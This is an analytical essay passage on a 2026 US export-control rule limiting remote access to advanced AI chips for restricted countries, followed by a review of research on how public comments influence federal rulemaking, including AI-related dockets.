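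A customer might rent 700 chips at each of ten data centres and stay below the limit at every one. BIS anticipated this and counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. That definition clearly covers one operator with several connected buildings, but it is less clear whether it covers ten unrelated operators whose customer connects the machines over the internet and exchanges results only occasionally.

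The law firms also describe the counting differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies" based in the restricted countries, and Wiley to computing provided to "an entity". The difference could matter if two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 400 H100s in the same building. Together they would use about 12.6 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each firm alone would be well under it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how computing is added up.

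The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers must get authorisation before it starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies to foreign machines in which American chips make up only a small part of the value, which other export rules might exempt. BIS can extend the licence requirement by informing one party that certain exports carry too much risk, so the new rule allows more control by letter.

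BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, provided that someone files a report online. These systems choose which products or videos to show a user, for example based on earlier purchases. The definition, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. The exemption lets Chinese online shops and social networks serve their foreign customers. The exemption is hard to police because chips that rank videos can train a language model at other times. An exporter would need to see what software runs on the machines or trust the data centre operator's account of it.

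### Checking the customer's customer

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which would normally give the exporter a reason not to ask. BIS therefore requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. Holland & Knight says BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre can't or won't answer. National Law Review calls a missing answer a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping, which seems slightly less strict.

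The checks extend beyond the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble as covering a customer outside the restricted countries that trains or helps to train models for a company inside them, or provides models to that company. For example, a start-up in Singapore might rent 2,000 chips, train a model and sell it to a firm in Shanghai. The chip exporter would need a licence if it had reason to know about this, even though the data centre's customer list would include only the Singaporean company.

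Researchers had proposed customer checks three years earlier, in 2023, but their proposal matches the BIS rule only fairly loosely. It gave the work to cloud companies under government oversight, while BIS placed much of it on exporters. BIS could also have developed the idea from its own 2024 cloud proposal or from the H200 rule, which already required Chinese buyers to screen remote users and applicants to list certain remote users. Banks had been using customer checks for decades, so the idea can't be credited to any single commenter. The public record does show that BIS asked about cloud access and received answers before it acted, which it had not done for the country allocations in 2025.

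### A rule that was supposedly there already

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for advanced chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains in the new preamble that this control "has never been limited" to shipments in which such a company was the final recipient or user. Under this reading, the control already covered chips in a third country if the Chinese company had bought them or was renting more than half of the data centre's computing. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

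BIS had some basis for this claim. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement applied to companies based in China wherever they operated (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). But a Chinese company that receives chips at its own building in Malaysia is different from one that rents time on someone else's chips. BIS also asked the public about rented machines when it issued the 2023 rule, which it would have had less need to do if the rule already covered them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with BIS's support for a bill to give it this power.

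Supporters of the new rule described the earlier situation as a gap. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). A narrower defence of BIS's position is that its reading covers only data centres where a restricted company is the buyer or the main user, so smaller rentals could still have been legal, and BIS might have been asking about those. This would be little help to a company that relied on the 2009 opinion. Comments on the new rule can put the objection on record, but they can't change what BIS says an older rule meant at the time.

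### What became of the 2025 requests

The November rule formally rescinded most of the 2025 framework, as BIS had promised 18 months earlier. It removed the country allocations, the special authorisations for data centres, and entry 4E091, which controlled model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

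BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement and returned to a list of countries. It restored the requirements for the groups it already considered risky and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five countries, chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The rule doesn't put that decision to public comment.

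BIS abolished the exception for orders of up to 1,700 chips a year. In the 2025 docket, Anthropic had wanted to tighten the exception and the Semiconductor Industry Association had called it outdated. In the five new countries, a buyer without an American parent now needs a licence even for one advanced chip, which goes further than Anthropic had asked. In most allied countries, a buyer can order any number without a licence unless the data-centre test applies, which gives the association most of what it wanted.

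The end of the allocations also resolved the association's complaint about how unfinished wafers were counted. But BIS created a new licensing problem by making it harder for factories and packaging companies to show that a chip is not an advanced AI chip when its designer lacks approval. Holland & Knight warns that unapproved designers in countries such as Israel will face immediate disruption.

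With the rule rescinded, the disputes over the weights control and its moving floor no longer matter either. These changes match the objections only in a weak sense, because removing a whole rule satisfies every objection to its details. The rescission also removed the only published export control written specifically for model weights, five months after BIS had controlled two models by letter.

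### Speed against comment

BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military policy. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules this way, and WilmerHale sees it as evidence that the government was divided about issuing the rule. Influence is also harder to trace when commenters write to BIS but Treasury and the Council chose the wording. Even if BIS agreed with a correction, it might still have to persuade both of them to accept it.

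The government's best argument for acting first is again the risk of stockpiling, which is real for shipments to the five new countries. The argument is weaker for rented computing, because a Chinese company cannot stockpile machine hours and the provider can cut off the company's access when the rule takes effect.

A company could still rush to finish a training run and keep the weights. A cluster of 100,000 rented chips performing 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would complete more than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days at full speed, enough to train a frontier model. However, the rule gave data centres already serving restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS thus accepted a longer delay for existing customers than a 60-day comment period alone would have caused, though revising the rule afterwards would have taken more time.

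Secrecy could not have achieved much here either. The House had voted on the subject ten months earlier, and two of the law firms called the rule "long-awaited". Companies knew that BIS was likely to restrict remote access, but not how it would count chips, which countries it would add or what it would ask of chip designers. Prior comment would have been most useful on these points. BIS might have learned that its test was ambiguous before data centres had to apply it, and Israeli designers could have asked for approval before their factories stopped shipping.

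The rule's doubtful legal basis is another reason BIS should have consulted first. WilmerHale thinks BIS may be regulating a service that foreign companies provide, rather than an export. Court review of export controls is limited, so a company that thinks BIS exceeded its powers has few ways to challenge the rule other than submitting a comment, which is much less effective than a lawsuit.

The timetable is at least better than in 2025, when the comment deadline and the compliance date fell on the same day. Comments are due on 19 January 2027, and the 90 days for existing data centres end on 17 February, so officials have 29 days to correct the test before the licence deadline. That is enough time to define how to add up customers' chips, if the three bodies behind the rule can agree.

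## What studies of public comments show about influence

It is too early to say which comments on the November 2026 chip rule officials will act on. Researchers have studied thousands of other federal rules, but the studies that measure whether comments changed anything mostly cover environmental, financial and other domestic rules. Several groups have recently examined what people tell governments about AI. They describe the comments in detail but hardly measure their effect.

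### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register for eight terms, including "frontier model" and "open model weights", and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments.

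Tran and colleagues excluded most of these comments from their analysis. They removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, 8,327 of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that comments this short rarely contain much substance. They also removed extra attachments and near-identical letters. In one pair, a skilled artist and the owner of a small animation business described their careers and their fear of AI in almost the same words. After these exclusions, 2,664 comments remained.

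A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted each citation and the sentence it supported. To check the model, the researchers marked the citing sentences in 101 comments by hand. About 82 percent of the sentences the model extracted were correct, and it found about 90 percent of those the researchers had marked. Of the 26,540 citations they sorted, 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government sources and 6 percent to legal ones.

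Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues estimated how many each type of commenter would include in comments of the same length. The last column below applies their ratios to the four citations they estimate for a typical business comment.

| Commenter | Rate compared with businesses | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
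| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

By the same estimates, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a university comment has about as many citations as a business comment twice its length. The gap between universities and businesses is widest for research articles, which universities cite about eight times as often as businesses do. Trade associations cite legal sources more than three times as often as companies do, perhaps because companies leave legal arguments to their associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association's filings on the chip rules, which include arguments about what section 4817 requires, fit this pattern.

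Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the 4,451 citations to research in the comments. This share did not differ significantly by type of commenter. Officials therefore hear of new findings early, but without the corrections that reviewers might have asked for. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest may have been too recent to have done so.

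Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 made 54.8 percent of all such citations, averaging about 55 each, compared with fewer than three each for the rest. The 38 include 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations, so heavy self-citation isn't confined to industry. The people who ran an experiment can often explain it best, so citing one's own work isn't necessarily a fault. But an official reading a comment with 50 citations may be seeing the views of only one team.

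Tran and colleagues don't name the 40 dockets or the agencies, so readers can't tell whether BIS is one of the ten. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal probably isn't among the dockets, because it never led to a final rule. One of their regressions covers only 26 dockets, and they don't explain why. If they included every answer to the AI Action Plan request, that docket supplied nearly three quarters of the comments they started with.

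The study's main limitation is that it doesn't measure whether the comments had any effect, so the number of citations in a comment doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone. Many of the consultations never led to a binding rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare the comments with. They also didn't examine what commenters used each citation for.

### Whose concerns officials took up

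*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared public comments on the AI Action Plan with the finished plan. The study used topic modelling, in which software treats groups of words that tend to occur together as topics, to find the topics in the comments, and then looked for the same topics in the plan. Individuals wrote mainly about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with developing it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

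Matching topics are rather weak evidence of influence. A company that wants looser export controls and a researcher who wants tighter ones both write about export controls, so the plan can cover a commenter's topic without adopting what the commenter asked for. The White House had also stated the plan's aims in its request for comments, so it would presumably have written about many of these subjects even if it had received no letters.

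Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the same consultation and found that companies were "far from monolithic", though they broadly supported American leadership and light regulation. Civil society groups put more weight on reducing risks, trust and accountability. Weeks after the consultation deadline, Anthropic and the chip industry gave BIS opposite advice on the Diffusion Framework.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares NTIA's request for comments on open model weights with consultations in Australia and Colombia. It examines how each government reached the public, what background it gave, whether it tried to attract a broad range of people, who responded, and whether it showed that it had used the responses. Australia received 510 submissions and Colombia 73. The paper counts 326 for NTIA, slightly fewer than the agency's own count. Individuals sent 74 percent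 of the American comments and 36 percent of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, 57.5 percent of respondents came from academia.

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was really listening. That seems too harsh on NTIA, which said it based its findings largely on comments and outreach. Its advice against restricting open weights for now also suited the anonymous individuals who commented. They made up about a third of all individual commenters and strongly favoured open models. The complaint about a missing feedback loop is fairer, because NTIA gave commenters no way to find out what happened to their suggestions.

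They also criticize the governments for hearing from less than one percent of their people. Low participation matters less here than it would in a vote, because NTIA was asking how much risk a model adds to existing tools, and a few good answers to that would be more useful than many poor ones. A more serious problem is that the Australian government did not publish who took part in its roundtables and online town hall, which drew 549 participants, more than its written consultation.

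### Whether rules change

Outside AI, researchers have compared public comments with the rules that followed. According to Tran and colleagues, studies from 1998 and 2002 found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not, as summarised in *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026).

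Love's finding in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) is less encouraging for companies. Across 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the rule. Tran and colleagues report that the comments agencies cited and then rejected came especially often from well-resourced groups.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies over ten years. Language models linked the comments to the provisions they discussed and to the agencies' replies. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. They acknowledged most of the rest without taking a side.

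Spangher and colleagues also looked for commenters' wording in the final rules. Agencies had taken wording directly from 26 percent of the comments linked to provisions they added, and from 11 percent of those linked to provisions they modified. These figures leave out requests that led to no change, so they don't measure a commenter's chance of success. Human reviewers confirmed 80 percent of the cases of direct copying they checked.

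Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* studied rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy significantly less often. Agencies gave especially detailed answers to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy because of them.

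BIS followed this pattern closely in 2023, when it clarified parts of its chip rule but kept the policy. BIS didn't have to answer those comments, so the preference for small fixes probably comes more from how officials work than from the law on comments.

Love's one-third counts citations, the 36 percent in Spangher and colleagues' data counts answered comments, and Shapiro's 42 percent counts issues, so these similar figures are not the same result. None of them separates persuasion from prior agreement, because an official who has already decided to extend a deadline will agree with every comment that asks for an extension.

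Tran and colleagues report that Topazian and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But former regulators have a reason to remember being persuaded by data rather than by political pressure, and the comments they valued may not be the ones that changed their rules.

### One obligation at a time

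A long rule may contain hundreds of obligations, and a comment usually concerns only a few of them. Fan and Yao therefore broke EPA rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and followed each from the proposal to the final text. They started with 70,075 comments and 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, and could extract 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of the rulemakings.

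The agency revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations only within the same rulemaking, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agency proposes two rules with 100 obligations each. The first is controversial for other reasons, and the agency revises 80 percent of it. The second is routine, and the agency revises 40 percent. In both rules the agency ignores the comments completely, but commenters address 40 obligations in the first rule and only ten in the second. The totals are:

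- with comments: 32 + 4 = 36 revised out of 50, or 72 percent;
- without comments: 48 + 36 = 84 revised out of 150, or 56 percent.

The gap is 16 points, almost as large as the real one, although no comment had any effect.

Fan and Yao estimate that, within a rulemaking, heavy comment multiplies the odds of revision by 1.54, but the plausible range runs from 0.83, a slight reduction, to 2.87, a large increase. They don't claim that the true effect is zero, only that their data can't determine whether heavy comment makes revision more or less likely.

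There is stronger evidence that comments don't explain most revisions. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, while the agency revised more than 6,000. Even if comments had led the agency to revise all 684, roughly nine in ten revisions would still have had another cause, such as White House review, a lawsuit or staff changing their minds.

That figure may be too high, because the study misses many of the comments most likely to be technical. More than half of EPA's comments consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments. If an engineer's PDF about an emission limit was not among them, that limit may appear in their data as an obligation nobody mentioned.

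### Why the studies disagree

Even the measured share of proposed duties that survive depends heavily on the study's method. The percentages below come from the counts each study reports. Leahey's figures, published on the law blog Notice & Comment, cover several hundred pairs of proposed and final rules.

| Study | Unchanged | Changed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Yao | 48% | 50% | 2% |
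| Spangher and colleagues | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| Leahey | About a third | Few | Most |

Leahey concludes that the process works like a filter, in which a duty either passes or disappears. Judging by Fan and Yao's numbers, agencies instead edit duties heavily. Differences between agencies may explain part of this disagreement, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers matched sentences. If an agency thoroughly rewrites a duty, strict matching records one removal and one addition, while loose matching records a change. Spangher and colleagues counted about 70,000 removed provisions and 72,000 new ones. Because these totals are so similar, some of the new provisions are probably removed duties in new words.

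Software is also poor at telling important changes from trivial ones. Fan and Yao had it classify changes by how similar the two texts were. Then, without seeing the result, they made their own judgement based on whether a company would have to behave differently. They agreed with the software on whether a change was merely editorial little more often than chance would produce, and the number of editorial changes in their main comparison fell from 58 to 15. Changes to frontier AI rules would be especially hard to classify. Lowering a chip threshold from 4,800 to 2,400 changes one number, and METR's proposal to replace "performance" with "safety" in BIS's question about red-team tests would have changed one word. Software that compares sentences would detect almost no difference in either case.

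The studies also disagree about business. Yackee and Yackee found that rules moved towards what business wanted. Fan and Yao's data seem to show the opposite, since obligations were more likely to receive only editorial changes when most of their commenters were organisations, but that result rests on 15 editorial changes and is inconclusive within a single rulemaking. Fan and Yao also had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, because the government's data do not show the name of the commenter's organisation. With a stricter method of guessing, organisations were the majority of commenters on only four of 111 heavily discussed obligations.

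They also found that the agency revised 62.3 percent of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to contradict the idea that agencies follow commenters' wishes, but "revised" covers a change in either direction. An agency might weaken one reporting duty because a company objected and strengthen another because a campaign group said it did not go far enough, and both would count as revisions. Yackee and Yackee looked at which way the rule moved, so both results can be right.

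### Mass campaigns and Congress

Mass comment campaigns, which submit large numbers of identical letters, seem to have little measurable influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues cite Balla and colleagues (2022) for this view, and it is one reason they removed duplicates from their own data.

Comment campaigns may still influence rules indirectly. In *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord identified coalitions of commenters and, for a random sample of rules, coded by hand whether each coalition got what it wanted. The same work's *Chapter 5 Conclusion* suggests that campaigns influence agencies mostly by attracting members of Congress. Members of Congress tend to be more involved when campaigns are large, and coalitions with more of them on their side are more likely to win. Large campaigns and congressional involvement could have a common cause, though, since heavy press coverage of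 a rule attracts both letters and politicians.

The quality of a politician's comment may matter more than the politician's committee or party position. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments by members of Congress on rules the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to others, but it responded more to better comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, which Love's findings suggest is a doubtful sign of influence.

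Allies may be more useful to AI safety groups than a large number of comments. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Dwidar found that agencies change rules especially in response to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. In 2024, METR, Palisade Research and the Future of Life Institute each filed a separate comment with BIS. A joint letter with a chipmaker or a trade union might have carried more weight on the points where the signatories agreed, but it would have had to leave out much of the groups' technical detail.

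Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments. They tested how well language models reproduce what people say about a proposed rule. Given proposals from 558 dockets, the models mostly produced points that no human commenter had made. When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models' positions matched those of government bodies most often and those of labour unions least often. The test had models write comments, so it doesn't prove that they would summarise other people's comments unfairly, but an agency that relies on them to sort 10,000 comments would do well to check whether they do.

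### Capture through information

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, a subtler form of regulatory capture than the usual examples of favours or promised jobs. Regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the material they submit. Courts expect an agency to respond to significant comments, so officials work through even long filings point by point, while groups without engineers or lawyers can't follow the argument or afford to reply. The companies then set the terms of the discussion, even if every statement in their filings is true.

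Suppose one company's filing raises 200 technical points and 20 other commenters raise one point each. If officials spend an hour on every point, the company gets 200 of their 220 hours, or 91 percent, without bribing or deceiving anyone.

*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent huge comments that appeared to be aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. According to Fan and Yao, Libgober and Rashin found that most comments in high-stakes financial rulemaking only supplied information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. The two findings are compatible, because a company preparing a lawsuit has no need to announce it.

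Spangher and colleagues think their data confirm Wagner's theory, but Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. The two groups reached opposite conclusions largely because they measured different things.

Spangher and colleagues classified comments by their main concern. Economic costs were the main concern in 63 percent of industry's comments, and legal questions in 67 percent of law firms' comments. Agencies have to address both subjects, while individuals wrote about many others. But a company could write about costs in one clear page that an official reads in five minutes, so confirming the theory would require showing that such comments crowded out the rest. Scientific and technical questions were the main concern in only 15 percent of industry's comments, barely more than the 14 percent for expert organisations.

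Tran and colleagues counted citations and found that businesses supply fewer. But they compared comments of equal length, although length is one of the advantages Wagner had in mind, and they excluded attached reports. The result counts against a narrow version of the theory, in which industry submits large amounts of research to AI dockets. It provides little evidence about a company that submits ten times as many pages as anyone else.

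Citation counts also leave out companies' inside information, which gives them their greatest advantage. When the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that unfinished wafers would count several times against a country's allocation, it was describing its members' own production lines. A company can likewise report what its unreleased model did in a test, or claim that a safeguard would cost $50 million. Officials can read a cited paper but often have no way to check these statements, so a comment without footnotes may give a company more control over the decision than a comment with many.

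Interviews suggest that companies have better ways to influence policy than written comments. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider, and nine mentioned information management. These are informed opinions from a small group, so they identify possible channels of influence but don't measure how well any of them works.

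Tran and colleagues' data can't confirm or refute the experts' main point, because a docket opens only after somebody has chosen its subject. Tran and colleagues accept that AI companies have an enormous advantage in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. A company that can persuade the White House to drop a reporting rule has little reason to write a well-documented comment on it. Few citations from industry could therefore reflect strong influence as easily as weak influence.

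Both theories could also apply to researchers in the role usually given to industry. RAND staff reportedly sent the White House written drafts for the 2023 executive order, and the safety researchers who wrote much of the European code decided which risks it listed. They had knowledge that officials lacked, and they used it before most of the public saw a text. Whether that counts as capture or good advice depends on whose interests the result served, which can't be determined by counting citations or comparing drafts.

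### What carries over to AI and export controls

Most of these findings come from agencies whose rules people can challenge in court, and Wagner's theory depends on the threat of such lawsuits. The law shields BIS from most of them, so companies have little to gain from overloading the record of an export-control rule with information. Information capture through comments is therefore likely to be weaker at BIS than at EPA.

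The number of comments differs too. BIS counted 43 relevant comments on its first big chip rule, while Fan and Yao's 36 EPA rulemakings averaged nearly 2,000 each. BIS officials could read every filing carefully, so there is little risk of a researcher's comment being overlooked there, but that risk was real in the AI Action Plan consultation. In Spangher and colleagues' data, a provision that attracts any comments typically attracts only two, which suggests that a precise technical comment can stand out even on a crowded docket.

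Findings about business influence are harder to apply to frontier AI. Yackee and Yackee compared business with everyone else, which works when an industry has a common interest in weaker rules. In frontier AI, chipmakers want to sell abroad, some developers want to deny chips to their competitors, and companies that build on open models want free access to weights. A finding that "business" prevailed would not show which of these groups got what it wanted.

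Agencies also choose how much comment to invite. According to the Niskanen Center, Potter found that they propose complicated rules and short comment periods when interest groups pressure them. BIS can also issue a rule without proposing it first. Studies limited to comments on proposed rules don't cover that choice, although it may affect outsiders' influence more than anything they write.

For the same reason, research that compares proposed rules with final ones can hardly cover frontier AI. Spangher and colleagues could trace what happened to proposed provisions in 6,954 dockets, all of which had both a proposed and a final rule. Their data include NTIA and NIST, though only 43 percent of NIST's comments were usable. BIS's chip rules and its reporting rule each lack either a proposed or a final version, so researchers cannot apply Fan and Yao's method to them. The European code would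 be a better subject because its drafts are public.
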